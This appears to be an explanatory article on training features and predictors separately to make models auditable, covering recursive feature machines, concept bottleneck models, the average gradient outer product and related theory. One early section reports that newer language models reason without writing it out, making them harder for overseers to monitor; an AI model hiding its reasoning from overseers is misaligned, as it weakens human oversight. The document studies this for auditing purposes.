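# Training features and predictors in separate steps to make models easier to audit

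## Why separate learning features from making predictions?

Most machine-learning models make a prediction in two stages. They compute quantities from the input, called features, and then a part called the predictor combines the features into an output. Most neural networks learn the features and the predictor together, and the resulting features are hard for a person to interpret. This is a problem for an auditor, meaning anyone who has to check what a model is doing before people rely on it.

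Some researchers learn the features and the predictor in separate steps. The recursive feature machine (RFM) alternates between fitting a predictor and re-estimating which input directions affect its predictions. The concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses the input to predict concepts that people have named, then predicts the output from those concepts alone.

A model might, for example, predict California house prices from each house's latitude, longitude, age and number of rooms. Price depends a good deal on distance from the sea, which is not one of these inputs. But the coast runs from northwest to southeast, so a weighted sum of latitude and longitude approximates that distance fairly well. This weighted sum is a feature. A predictor could then subtract a fixed amount from the price for each mile inland and add a fixed amount for each room. An analyst could write both the feature and the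 predictor by hand, but a neural network has to learn them.

A neural network usually learns its features and its predictor end to end, meaning that both are trained together with a single loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the real values, such as predicted prices from real ones. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the network to lower the loss.

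The loss measures only price error. Suppose one network computes distance from the sea, a, and size, b, and predicts the price as 3b − 2a. Another network computes p = a + b and q = b − a, and predicts 0.5p + 2.5q. The two formulas are algebraically equal, so the networks make the same predictions and have the same loss, yet neither p nor q is a distance or a size. Nonlinear steps between layers rule out some of these mixtures in a real network, but nothing in the loss favours the readable version. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a common result, in which single units encode several unrelated features.

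*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) provides some direct evidence that features are hard to read from an ordinary network. The study trained such a network to identify bird species from photographs, then fitted linear probes, which are small predictors that try to detect a chosen property from a network's internal activations, for 112 attributes such as wing colour. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for networks that had learned the attributes as an explicit first step. The comparison slightly favours the explicit networks, since they could shape all their layers around the attribute labels and a probe cannot. A nonlinear probe might also have recovered more. Still, birders use these attributes to tell species apart, and a network that was good at the same task did not represent them in a form that was easy to read.

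### Why the question has become more pressing

Overseers of language models have been able to work around unreadable features by reading the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. A person or a second model can check this reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

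Written reasoning is becoming a weaker part of that evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team on 3 December, explains that more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in words. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The day before, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening in its own tests.

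Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's activations directly have become more urgent. Whether developers should also train models differently depends on whether internals built to be readable are easier to check than internals decoded after training. Gao and colleagues give the main reason to think they are. Most tools for decoding a finished model work through an approximation of it, which can differ from what the model computes. They also caution that researchers have tested most architectures designed to be readable only at small or moderate scale.

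### What a fixed kernel cannot learn

A model with a fixed kernel makes predictions without learning features, so it shows the prediction step on its own. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. One example is the Laplace kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / L). Two identical houses score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between their rows of numbers grows. The bandwidth L sets how quickly it falls.

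Kernel ridge regression predicts the price of a new house from its similarity to houses that have already sold. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, give the standard formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y

X holds the n houses in the training data, and y holds their prices. K(X, X) is an n-by-n table of similarities between training houses, and K(x, X) is a row of n similarities between the new house and each training house. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Everything to the right of K(x, X) is a list of n weights, α, one per training house, so the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities. The matrix inverse corrects for redundancy, so five near-identical houses on one street share their influence instead of being counted five times, as they would be in a plain sum. A larger λ gives a smoother fit that follows individual sales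 less closely. Fitting takes one linear solve, with no gradient descent.

The prices y enter this formula only through α. The analyst chooses the kernel K beforehand, and the data do not change it.

A toy example shows how a fixed distance can distort predictions. Each house has two columns, longitude and the last digit of its plot number, both rescaled to 0 or 1. House A, at (0, 0), sold for $800,000, and house B, at (1, 1), sold for $200,000. A new house at (0, 1) has A's longitude and B's plot digit. It is at distance 1 from both, so the kernel treats them as equally similar to it, and if prices are measured from their average, the formula predicts $500,000. If the distance ignored plot digits, the new house would be at the same point as A, and the prediction would be $800,000, or slightly less with λ above zero. Two sales are too few to show which column matters. Two thousand could be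 enough, but kernel ridge regression would still have no adjustable parameter for reducing the useless column's effect on the distance. It would have to compensate by adjusting the weights on individual houses.

Kernel regression is ordinary linear regression on a list of features, possibly infinite, that the choice of kernel settles in advance. A fixed kernel therefore learns no features from data. A well-known theory treats the training of very wide neural networks as kernel regression, and the main objection to it in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) is that it leaves out feature learning altogether.

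Fixing features in advance can severely handicap a predictor. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) considers a limit in which the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in proportion. In that limit, ridge regression with a broad class of fixed kernels does no better than the best linear predictor, however nonlinear the true relationship is. A table with eight columns is far from this limit, so the result may not apply to it.

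Neural networks show the same contrast when feature learning is switched off. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one at its random starting values and trained every layer of the other. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer errors on new ones, and its first layer had learned to weight the pixels where glasses sit.

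So a fixed kernel does little to help an auditor. The weights α show which past sales influence a prediction, but not which columns do. A model that learns features in a separate step would help, because the auditor could inspect those features.

### Three ways to separate the steps

An RFM alternates between two steps. It fits a kernel predictor, then measures how sensitive the predictor's output is to each direction in the input and rescales the kernel's distance to match. Beaglehole and colleagues say this usually takes ten or fewer rounds. On California housing data, their version of the method ranked longitude as the most important column, which fits the idea that houses near the sea cost more. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) points out that the sensitivity measurement works on any differentiable predictor. Kernel regression is an appealing choice because it doesn't learn features itself, so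 any feature learning must happen in the second step, which an auditor can inspect.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted to reduce the compute needed for training as well as make models easier to audit. They argue that end-to-end training selects early features using a half-trained predictor, so those features can be uninformative. An RFM finishes fitting the predictor before it updates the features.

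In a **sequential** CBM, a concept encoder first learns to predict named concepts from the input, using training examples that people have labelled with those concepts. Its weights are then frozen, and a label predictor learns to predict the answer from the encoder's predicted concepts. For house prices, someone would first have to label each house in the training data as renovated or not, and as having a sea view or not. Koh and colleagues also train an "independent" version, in which the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and uses the encoder's predictions only when the model is in use. It belongs in the same group because neither version uses the error in the final answer to train the encoder.

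A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has an encoder that predicts named concepts and a predictor that uses those concepts to produce an answer. The two can also be trained jointly, using gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of the concept error and the answer error. Koh and colleagues explain that with no weight on concept error, this is ordinary end-to-end training, and that as the weight grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. At any weight in between, the encoder can make a concept depart from its label if doing so improves the answer. A joint CBM therefore separates the encoder and predictor in its architecture but not in its optimisation, and an auditor cannot tell from the concept names alone how far the concepts have departed from their labels.

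The distinction also applies to kernels. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) puts an adjustable weight on each input column, applies kernel ridge regression, and finds the weights and the predictor by solving one optimisation problem. *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (2023) does the same with a general linear transformation instead of column weights. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes an RFM as a learned linear transformation followed by a standard kernel, which is almost the same architecture. But an RFM resets its transformation by a rule based on the predictor's sensitivities, instead of choosing it to minimise the prediction error.

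Probes fall outside all three groups. For example, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses recursive feature machines (RFMs) as probes to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. These probes separate feature learning from prediction, but the model they inspect still learned its features end to end.

### Four tests of an auditable representation

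Training features and predictors separately does not by itself make a model auditable, and comparing methods requires a definition of "auditable". Gao and colleagues report that the field has no agreed way to measure the quality or completeness of a built-in explanation. Four tests cover most of what an auditor would want from a set of features.

Features are readable if a person can tell what each one is. "Longitude" and "bone spur" are readable, but a weighted mixture of forty columns probably isn't, even if its formula is short. Gao and colleagues warn that a sparse feature can still stand for several unrelated things, so a small number of active features, which researchers often treat as a sign of clarity, doesn't guarantee it.

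*Completeness* means that the features carry everything the prediction uses. Some concept models add a side channel, a second path from the input to the answer that bypasses the named concepts, usually to win back accuracy. An auditor who reads only the concepts then misses whatever the prediction takes from the side channel. An RFM is complete in one respect, because if its kernel gives a direction in the input zero weight, two houses that differ only in that direction must receive the same prediction. But there is a tradeoff between completeness and readability. The raw input is complete but explains nothing, while a short list of named concepts may leave out much of what determines a house's price.

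*Control* means that changing a feature changes the output as expected. This needs testing because a probe can find a concept in a network that doesn't use it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy, but their sensitivity measurement unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. To check this, they edited the photographs. Giving every face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to a little above chance. In a CBM, the auditor can make the change inside the model by overwriting a predicted concept and observing the output. Koh and colleagues caution that this tests the model rather than the world, so switching off "sea view" shows how the model prices a view but not what the view is really worth. They also caution that if the encoder predicts a concept badly, there is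 no reason to expect a meaningful response to editing it.

*Stable features survive retraining.* An audit is much less useful if retraining on the same data with a different random seed produces different features. Steady accuracy doesn't guarantee stable features. The ordinary bird classifier that Koh and colleagues trained had an error rate of 17.5%, and two standard deviations across random seeds was only 0.8 points. But networks with identical predictions can differ completely inside, as the example of p and q showed. A basic RFM starts from the same neutral distance every time and solves each fit exactly, so a rerun with the same data and settings returns the same features. A harder test of an RFM's stability is to retrain it on a new sample of houses.

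## How does a recursive feature machine work?

Kernel ridge regression misprices the new house in the toy example because its distance counts a useless column as heavily as a useful one. A recursive feature machine keeps the regression and makes the distance adjustable. It replaces the ordinary squared distance between two inputs x and z with

(x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)

M is the feature matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each column of the data. If M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives the ordinary squared distance. If M has a 1 in the diagonal entry for longitude and zeros everywhere else, the distance ignores plot digits, as needed in the toy example. Entries off the diagonal let M weight combinations of columns. M must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means it never gives a negative squared distance.

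### The loop

Radhakrishnan and colleagues posted the method in 2022 and published it in *Science* in 2024. With the small refinements that are now usual, it goes like this:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all columns count equally.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression, using the current M in the distance. This gives the weights α and a predictor f.
3. At each training point, compute the gradient of f, which is the list of slopes of the prediction with respect to each input column.
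4. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and average these matrices over the training points. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
5. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the round whose predictor had the lowest error on validation data, which the fitting never used.

In symbols, with n training points:

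AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradients come from a formula. For the Laplace kernel with bandwidth L, ordinary calculus gives

∇f(x) = −(1/L) Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) M(x − xᵢ) / ‖x − xᵢ‖

where the distance in the denominator is the one computed with M. Every training house contributes to the slope at x, and nearby houses contribute most. One term causes trouble. At a training point, x coincides with one of the xᵢ, and the Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there with no defined slope. Beaglehole and colleagues simply leave that term out.

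Because of the factor M in the formula, a direction whose weight in M reaches exactly zero stays at zero in every later round. The predictor has no slope in that direction, so the next AGOP is zero there too. Small nonzero weights can grow again, because each round measures slopes with respect to the original columns and replaces M instead of multiplying it by a correction.

*A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct* (Trivedi, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple interpretation of the AGOP. For any step v in the input space, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average, over the data, of the squared slope of f along v. So when M equals the AGOP, the squared distance between two houses is the average squared price change that the previous predictor's slopes imply for the step from one to the other.

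### A worked example

Suppose the target function is f = x₁² + 0.1x₂ and the first fit recovers it exactly from four training points, though four would be far too few in practice. The gradient at any point is then (2x₁, 0.1).

| Point | Gradient | x₁ entry of outer product | Off-diagonal entry | x₂ entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0.1) | 4 | −0.2 | 0.01 |
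| (2, 1) | (4, 0.1) | 16 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| (−2, 1) | (−4, 0.1) | 16 | −0.4 | 0.01 |
| Average | (0, 0.1) | 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The AGOP is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.01. With this matrix as M, the squared distance is 10 times the squared difference in x₁ plus 0.01 times the squared difference in x₂. This stretches differences in x₁ by a factor of √10, about 3.2, and shrinks differences in x₂ to a tenth.

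Before the update, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the origin, and a Laplace kernel with L = 1 gives each a similarity of 0.37 to the origin. After the update, the similarity is 0.04 for (1, 0) and 0.90 for (0, 1). In the next regression, examples with similar x₁ will affect each other's predictions even when their x₂ values are far apart, and examples will be separated more sharply along x₁, the direction in which f bends.

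The bottom row of the table also shows why the method averages outer products instead of gradients. The average gradient is (0, 0.1), which would suggest that only column x₂ matters. The parabola falls on the left as steeply as it rises on the right, so its slopes cancel when averaged. The outer product prevents this cancellation by squaring the slopes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind. They generated 1,000 examples with 30 columns of random +1s and −1s, added noise, and set the answer to the product of the first two columns. The slope in the first column is then the value of the second, which is positive as often as negative, so the average gradient is close to zero in every column. The RFM's matrix still identified the first two columns as the relevant ones.

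In a second experiment from the same paper, the researchers took photographs of 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks and added a small star in the corner of each. The star's colour indicated the correct class. An RFM's first predictor classified every training image correctly but only 55.8% of new images, where guessing would score 50%. Over three rounds, M's weight shifted onto the star's pixels and accuracy on new images rose to 100%. The researchers had used a ridge penalty to make this slow enough to observe, and without it a single round was enough. Accuracy on the training images was 100% throughout, so it did not show whether the features had improved, which is a good reason to choose the round using validation data.

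### What a good matrix is worth

If M is right, the regression that follows can become very easy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the simplest case, a linear function f(x) = βᵀx. Its gradient is β everywhere, so its AGOP is ββᵀ. With this matrix as M, the plain product kernel zᵀMz′ equals f(z)f(z′), the product of the correct answers for the two inputs, so the kernel already contains the function the regression has to find.

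There is also a more general proof for polynomials. Suppose the true function has degree p and depends on only r directions in a space of d columns. The number of examples needed grows like dᵖ with a fixed kernel, but like rᵖ with the true function's AGOP in the kernel. For a cubic in 100 columns that depends on two directions, dᵖ is 1,000,000 and rᵖ is 8. The actual number of examples also depends on constants, but the gap is still very large.

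The result assumes that the analyst already knows the true function's AGOP. An RFM has to approach that AGOP starting from a predictor that may be poor, and the result doesn't show whether it succeeds. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) examine this question for linear predictors in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*.

### Full or diagonal

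An analyst can use the whole AGOP or keep only its diagonal, which holds one weight per column. The choice matters when the useful quantity combines several columns. Suppose a house's price depends only on its distance from the coast, measured as latitude plus longitude. The gradient has the same slope, g, in both columns, so all four entries of the AGOP equal g². The squared distance between two houses is then g² times the square of the summed differences in latitude and longitude. If one house is a degree north and a degree west of the other, this distance is zero, which is correct because both houses are equally far from the coast.

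The diagonal entries for latitude and longitude are both g², so using only the diagonal multiplies the ordinary distance by a constant. The update then contains no information about the direction of the coast.

Trivedi and colleagues measured this effect on artificial data with 50 columns of steadily declining importance. Weighting each column separately by its average slope worked well. They then rotated the data so that each important direction became a mixture of columns. After the rotation, the separate weights helped much less, while the full matrix performed about as well as before.

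Even so, the diagonal is often a sensible choice for tables. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that each column of a table tends to mean something by itself, unlike a single pixel in a photograph. They try both versions and keep whichever performs better on validation data, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did on datasets with fewer than 5,000 examples. The diagonal version weights each column separately, so it can't represent a direction that mixes columns, which also keeps it from learning spurious mixtures.

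When the model has several outputs, such as one score for each tree species, each output has its own gradient. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) gives the usual definition, which adds the outer products of these gradients over the outputs. All outputs then share one M, so the matrix by itself doesn't show which species depends on which column.

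### Kernel, scale and number of rounds

The original experiments mostly use the Laplace kernel with a bandwidth of 10. The main alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/L²), which is flatter near zero distance and falls faster further out. For points half a bandwidth apart, the similarity is 0.78 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.61 with the Laplace. For points two bandwidths apart, it is 0.02 and 0.14. The Gaussian kernel therefore gives smoother predictors, which follow abrupt changes less easily than those from the Laplace kernel.

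Beaglehole and colleagues search over a wider family of kernels, varying the exponent on the distance from 0.7 to 1.4. An exponent of 1 gives the Laplace kernel, and 2 would give the Gaussian. They also try a kernel that multiplies together a separate similarity for each column. *K-Inverse-RFM* and Tomàs and colleagues both include a kernel that doesn't use distance, the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)², in which M reweights a product of the two inputs.

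The overall size of M matters as well as its proportions, because scaling M acts like changing the bandwidth. Recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies every slope by 1,000. If M is the AGOP, every distance also grows by a factor of 1,000, and all the similarities fall towards zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues avoid this in their regression benchmark by rescaling the answers to a variance of 1. Beaglehole and colleagues divide M by its largest entry after every round. In the worked example, this gives entries of 1 and 0.001, which leave differences in x₁ unchanged and shrink differences in x₂ to about 3% of their size.

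The analyst can also centre the gradients, which means subtracting their average before taking outer products. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried both options on tabular data and kept whichever gave the lower validation error. In the worked example, centring removes the 0.1 from every gradient, so the weight on x₂ falls from 0.01 to zero. Centring gives zero weight to any column whose slope is constant, and the next predictor then cannot use that column. An auditor who sees a zero in M should therefore check whether the analyst centred the gradients before concluding that the column has no effect on the answer.

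Radhakrishnan and colleagues used up to five rounds on tabular data. Some problems need many more than the usual ten. For example, Tomàs and colleagues ran 60 rounds to train a recursive feature machine on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock.

The choice of round also determines which matrix the auditor receives. Beaglehole and colleagues return the M that the best predictor used in its distance. If the first round performs best on the validation data, M is the identity matrix and the model is ordinary kernel regression with no learned features. In later rounds, M reflects the sensitivities of the previous round's predictor. The chosen predictor has its own AGOP, which matches M only if the loop has converged.

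### The power, and a trap in the notation

Step 5 allows a power of the AGOP because using the matrix itself can change the weights on different directions sharply. In the worked example, the AGOP makes a unit difference in x₁ count about 32 times as much as a unit difference in x₂. Its square root, which has entries of about 3.2 and 0.1, reduces that ratio to 5.6. A power below 1 keeps the ranking of directions but makes their weights less unequal, which is useful while the predictor is still poor.

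Papers apply M in different ways, so their powers of M are not always directly comparable. This account puts M inside the squared distance, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues do. Others multiply the data by M and then take an ordinary distance. The squared distance is then (x − z)ᵀM²(x − z), which doubles the power. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) multiplies the data by the square root of M, which is equivalent to putting M inside the squared distance and also works for kernels that don't use a distance.

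| Source | What enters the kernel | Update | Power of the AGOP inside the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | M inside the distance | M = AGOP | 1 |
| Tomàs and colleagues | M inside the distance | M = AGOP to the power s, commonly ½ | ½ |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, summary formula | data times M | M = AGOP to the power ¼ or ½ | ½ or 1 |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, detailed algorithm | data times the square root of M | M = AGOP divided by its largest entry | 1 |

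A power of ½ gives the original algorithm in the summary formula of Beaglehole and colleagues, but a gentler one in Tomàs and colleagues. Older statistics papers define this kind of distance with the inverse of M, so a large entry in M there means that a direction counts for less.

### Where the method came from

Statisticians had developed most of the parts of a recursive feature machine decades earlier. In *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives* (1987; journal version 1989), Härdle and Stoker studied outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of the columns through an unknown curve. By the chain rule, the gradient at any point equals the weights multiplied by the slope of the curve there. The average gradient is therefore proportional to the weights, so an analyst can find the relative importance of the columns without knowing the curve.

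Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, credit the AGOP to this work. That is slightly too much credit, because the method averages gradients rather than their outer products. It would fail on the parabola above, where the average slope is zero.

The outer product becomes necessary once the outcome depends on several weighted sums. Write the function as f(x) = h(Ux), where U is a matrix with one row for each relevant direction. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, give the formula for its AGOP over the whole population:

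E[∇f ∇fᵀ] = Uᵀ E[∇h ∇hᵀ] U

The U on either side confines the matrix to the relevant directions, so except in degenerate cases its main axes, or eigenvectors, recover them.

Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues already used this matrix in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* (2001), citing Samarov (1993) for the idea. The difficult part was estimating the gradients. The standard method fits a small linear regression to each data point's neighbours, and it needs at least one more neighbour than there are columns. With many columns the data are sparse, so the neighbourhoods have to be large and the gradient estimates become unreliable.

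They solved this by estimating the gradients repeatedly. They first made a rough estimate using spherical neighbourhoods and worked out which directions seemed to matter. Then they shortened the neighbourhoods in those directions, lengthened them in the others, and estimated the gradients again. In the notation used here, each round sets M to the identity plus a multiple of an estimated gradient outer product, and the multiple grows each round. Their default settings imply about 14 rounds for 1,000 observations.

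This method is very close to an RFM. Because the identity matrix stays in the sum, no direction can drop to zero weight. But the analyst has to specify in advance how many directions matter, and the method aims to find those directions, leaving prediction for later. In return, for up to three relevant directions, the error in estimating them is guaranteed to shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves the error. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, later achieved the same rate for a broad class of input distributions by smoothing the gradients.

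Trivedi and colleagues used the matrix as M in the distance for nearest-neighbour prediction, without assuming that only a few directions matter. Instead of fitting local regressions, they estimated each slope by moving one column slightly up and down and recording the change in a rough predictor's output. This takes little computation, and they proved that the estimate still converges to the right matrix as data accumulate. They estimated and applied the matrix once, without a loop. Learning a distance from labelled data is called metric learning, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues place the RFM's update within that field.

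The RFM combines the loop of Hristache and colleagues with Trivedi and colleagues' use of the matrix for prediction. Its main technical change is to replace local averaging with kernel ridge regression, which fits all the training points in one solve and gives the gradients by formula. The analyst doesn't have to choose a number of directions, because M can weight all of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the RFM resembles the 2001 method and say that it differs in the kind of predictor it uses. They arrived at the algorithm by a different route, after observing that trained neural networks appear to contain nearly the same matrix in their weights.

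## When does the alternation find the right features?

An RFM computes its first feature matrix from a predictor that hasn't learned any features yet. The alternation can work only if that predictor's steepest slopes point in roughly the right directions, even if its predictions are poor. Researchers have proved that the slopes do this under fairly strict conditions. The evidence for other cases is only experimental, and in some experiments the RFM settled on the wrong features.

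### Linear predictors

The mathematics is simplest for a linear predictor, because its slopes are the same everywhere. If the predicted price rises by w for each unit increase in a column, that column's diagonal entry in the AGOP is w².

Rescaling a column changes how heavily ridge regression penalises it. Suppose the RFM multiplies a column by b, and the regression then gives the rescaled column the coefficient a. The prediction changes by w = ab per unit of the original column. Ridge regression penalises a², which equals w²/b², so a column with a large b can have a large effect on the prediction while incurring only a small penalty.

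If b² is set to the square root of the AGOP entry, it equals |w_old|, the size of the previous round's slope, and the penalty becomes w²/|w_old|. Once w stops changing between rounds, this equals |w|. The RFM starts with a penalty of w² and ends with a penalty of |w|, which penalizes small slopes much more. Cutting a slope from 0.1 to zero reduces w² by only 0.01 but reduces |w| by 0.1, so small slopes tend to vanish.

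Statisticians call this procedure iteratively reweighted least squares. It solves a weighted regression, uses the solution to set new weights, and repeats. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) proves that a linear RFM is the same algorithm written in different variables. *Low-rank matrix recovery via iteratively reweighted least squares minimization* (Fornasier, Rauhut and Ward, 2010) developed a version for matrices, about half a century after the first versions for ordinary regression.

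When there are several outputs, the slopes form a matrix F with one row per output. The penalty then applies to the singular values of F, which measure how strongly F responds along each of its independent directions. Driving the small singular values towards zero leaves a low-rank matrix, which depends on only a few directions. Low-rank matrices are useful for problems such as filling in the gaps in a table of film ratings, where a few underlying tastes may explain most of the entries.

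The power of the AGOP, written q as it appears inside the squared distance, controls how strongly the RFM is biased towards low rank. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the penalty on a singular value σ behaves like σ to the power 2 − 2q. With q = 0 this is the ordinary ridge penalty, and with q = ½ it is the absolute value. At q = 1, the power in the original RFM, the penalty becomes a logarithm, which is even harsher on small values.

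### Weak signals vanish and strong ones shrink

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues extended this analysis to noisy data and worked out what happens in every round. They use q = ½ and assume that the true relationship is a low-rank matrix E plus noise. They also assume isotropic inputs, meaning that the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

With unlimited data, the first ridge fit is then E/(1 + λ). This is a shrunken copy of the true matrix, so it has exactly the right directions, and the first update finds the relevant subspace. Later updates keep these directions and change only their weights. Each direction can therefore be followed separately. If its true strength is √μ, the fitted strength f starts at √μ/(1 + λ) and changes by the rule

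f → √μ · s/(s + λ), where s = √(f² + ε)

Here, s is the direction's weight in M, and ε is a small constant that keeps the weight above zero. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, signals of size 1 and 0.3 develop as follows.

| True strength | First fit | Second fit | Third fit | Fourth fit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.533 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.044 | 0.025 | about 0.007 |

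The first fit shrinks both signals by a third, so their ratio stays the same. The weaker signal then gets a smaller weight, which increases the penalty for using it, so the next fit shrinks it further. In the limit, it almost disappears, although its true strength is nearly a third of the other's.

The stronger signal survives at half its true size. When ε is tiny, a signal larger than λ shrinks by λ, and a smaller one vanishes. Cheng and colleagues prove that no signal shrinks by more than λ. A smaller λ would therefore preserve more of both signals but also let in more noise.

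An auditor would read the weights in M, which in the limit are about 0.50 for the strong direction and 0.0123 for the weak one. A direction with no effect would have a weight of 0.0100. So a very small weight can mean either that a direction has no effect or that its effect was too small to offset the penalty.

### How much data the linear case needs

Real data are limited, so an RFM normally reuses the same rows in every round, and an error in one round's features could distort the next fit and grow. Cheng and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded under their assumptions. With d columns and n rows, the error in the feature matrix is at most a constant times √(d/n), with high probability. The same bound holds in every round, however many there are, and quadrupling the number of rows halves the bound.

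The proof also requires extreme input values to be rare and the number of relevant directions to be below a fixed limit. But the assumption of isotropic inputs is probably the most restrictive. In the California housing data, for example, latitude and longitude are correlated. When columns are correlated, ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others, so the first fit isn't a scaled copy of E. The learned directions can then rotate from round to round, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

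Cheng and colleagues also ran the method on two real datasets that break their assumptions. One task was to predict a missing word from the words around it, and the other was to identify a gene whose reading they had deleted from a lung cell's data. Each dataset had 20,000 columns and roughly a billion examples. As the sample size grew, the features approached those from a much larger sample at about the predicted rate. This suggests that the features are stable, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because the features they were compared with came from the same method.

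### Nonlinear targets

When the target is nonlinear, the first kernel fit resembles a simplified version of it. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied when this simplified version is good enough to find the right features. They used a diagonal RFM, which has one weight per column. Their main results are for columns that are randomly +1 or −1 and a target that is a polynomial in a few of them.

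One of their examples has 200 columns and the target

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

An ordinary kernel needs on the order of 200³, or eight million, examples to learn the triple product. With somewhat more than 200 examples, it can learn the first three terms. Those terms contain every relevant column, so the predictor's slopes show which columns to emphasise. After one update, the second fit can also learn the product. In the experiments, the three columns already stood out at about 24 examples, when the predictions were still poor.

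Other targets reveal their columns a few at a time. Take

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The first fit finds only x₁ and x₂. Once these have large weights, the kernel can fit products that include them much more easily, so x₁x₂x₃ is almost as easy to fit as x₃ alone. The next rounds can find x₃ and then x₄. With 500 columns, this worked with about 270 examples per round.

The "leap complexity" of a target, k, measures how well it suits this process. It is the largest number of new columns that any one term introduces when the terms are arranged in the order that makes this number smallest. Both targets above have k = 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, as d grows large, slightly more than d^(k − ½) examples per round are enough to learn the target in a fixed number of rounds.

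The guarantee also shows which features the method will miss. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆. The last term introduces two new columns at once. With about d examples per round, the method learns only the first three terms, so x₄ and x₆ look irrelevant even though they affect the target. The method would need more data to find them.

The method also differs from a standard RFM by drawing fresh examples in every round, rescaling the weights to a fixed total, and adding a small constant to every weight to keep columns from getting stuck at zero. Zhu and colleagues report that all these changes were essential, both in the theory and in their experiments on targets like the four-term one above.

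These results cover individual columns. Zhu and colleagues (2026) study directions that mix columns, which require the full matrix. They prove that the AGOP of the first kernel fit can recover all the relevant directions while the predictions are still inaccurate. For this, the simpler part of the target must already depend on every relevant direction, and no single column may dominate those directions too strongly. One of their test functions is a straight line plus a fourth-degree curve along the same direction. With 100 columns, a fixed kernel needs on the order of 100 million examples to learn the curve, but the AGOP can recover the direction from the straight line with slightly more than 100 examples.

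They also prove that the first update stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. Their experiments support the conjecture that the second fit then predicts better, but this has not been proved. There is also still no proof for the RFM as normally used, which fits a nonlinear predictor, updates a full matrix and reuses its data. Cheng and colleagues list this as an open problem.

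### Modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic is a hard test because the target has no simpler part for the first fit to find. The task is to predict a + b on a clock with p hours. With p = 12, for example, 8 + 9 gives 5. Knowing a alone doesn't help predict the answer, because every result is equally likely until b is known.

Mallinar and colleagues trained RFMs on this task with p = 61. Each RFM trained on some of the 61², or 3,721, possible pairs and predicted the rest. Each number is encoded as 61 columns, one containing a 1 and the others 0, so a pair takes up 122 columns. The kernel regression had no ridge penalty and fitted the training pairs exactly in every round.

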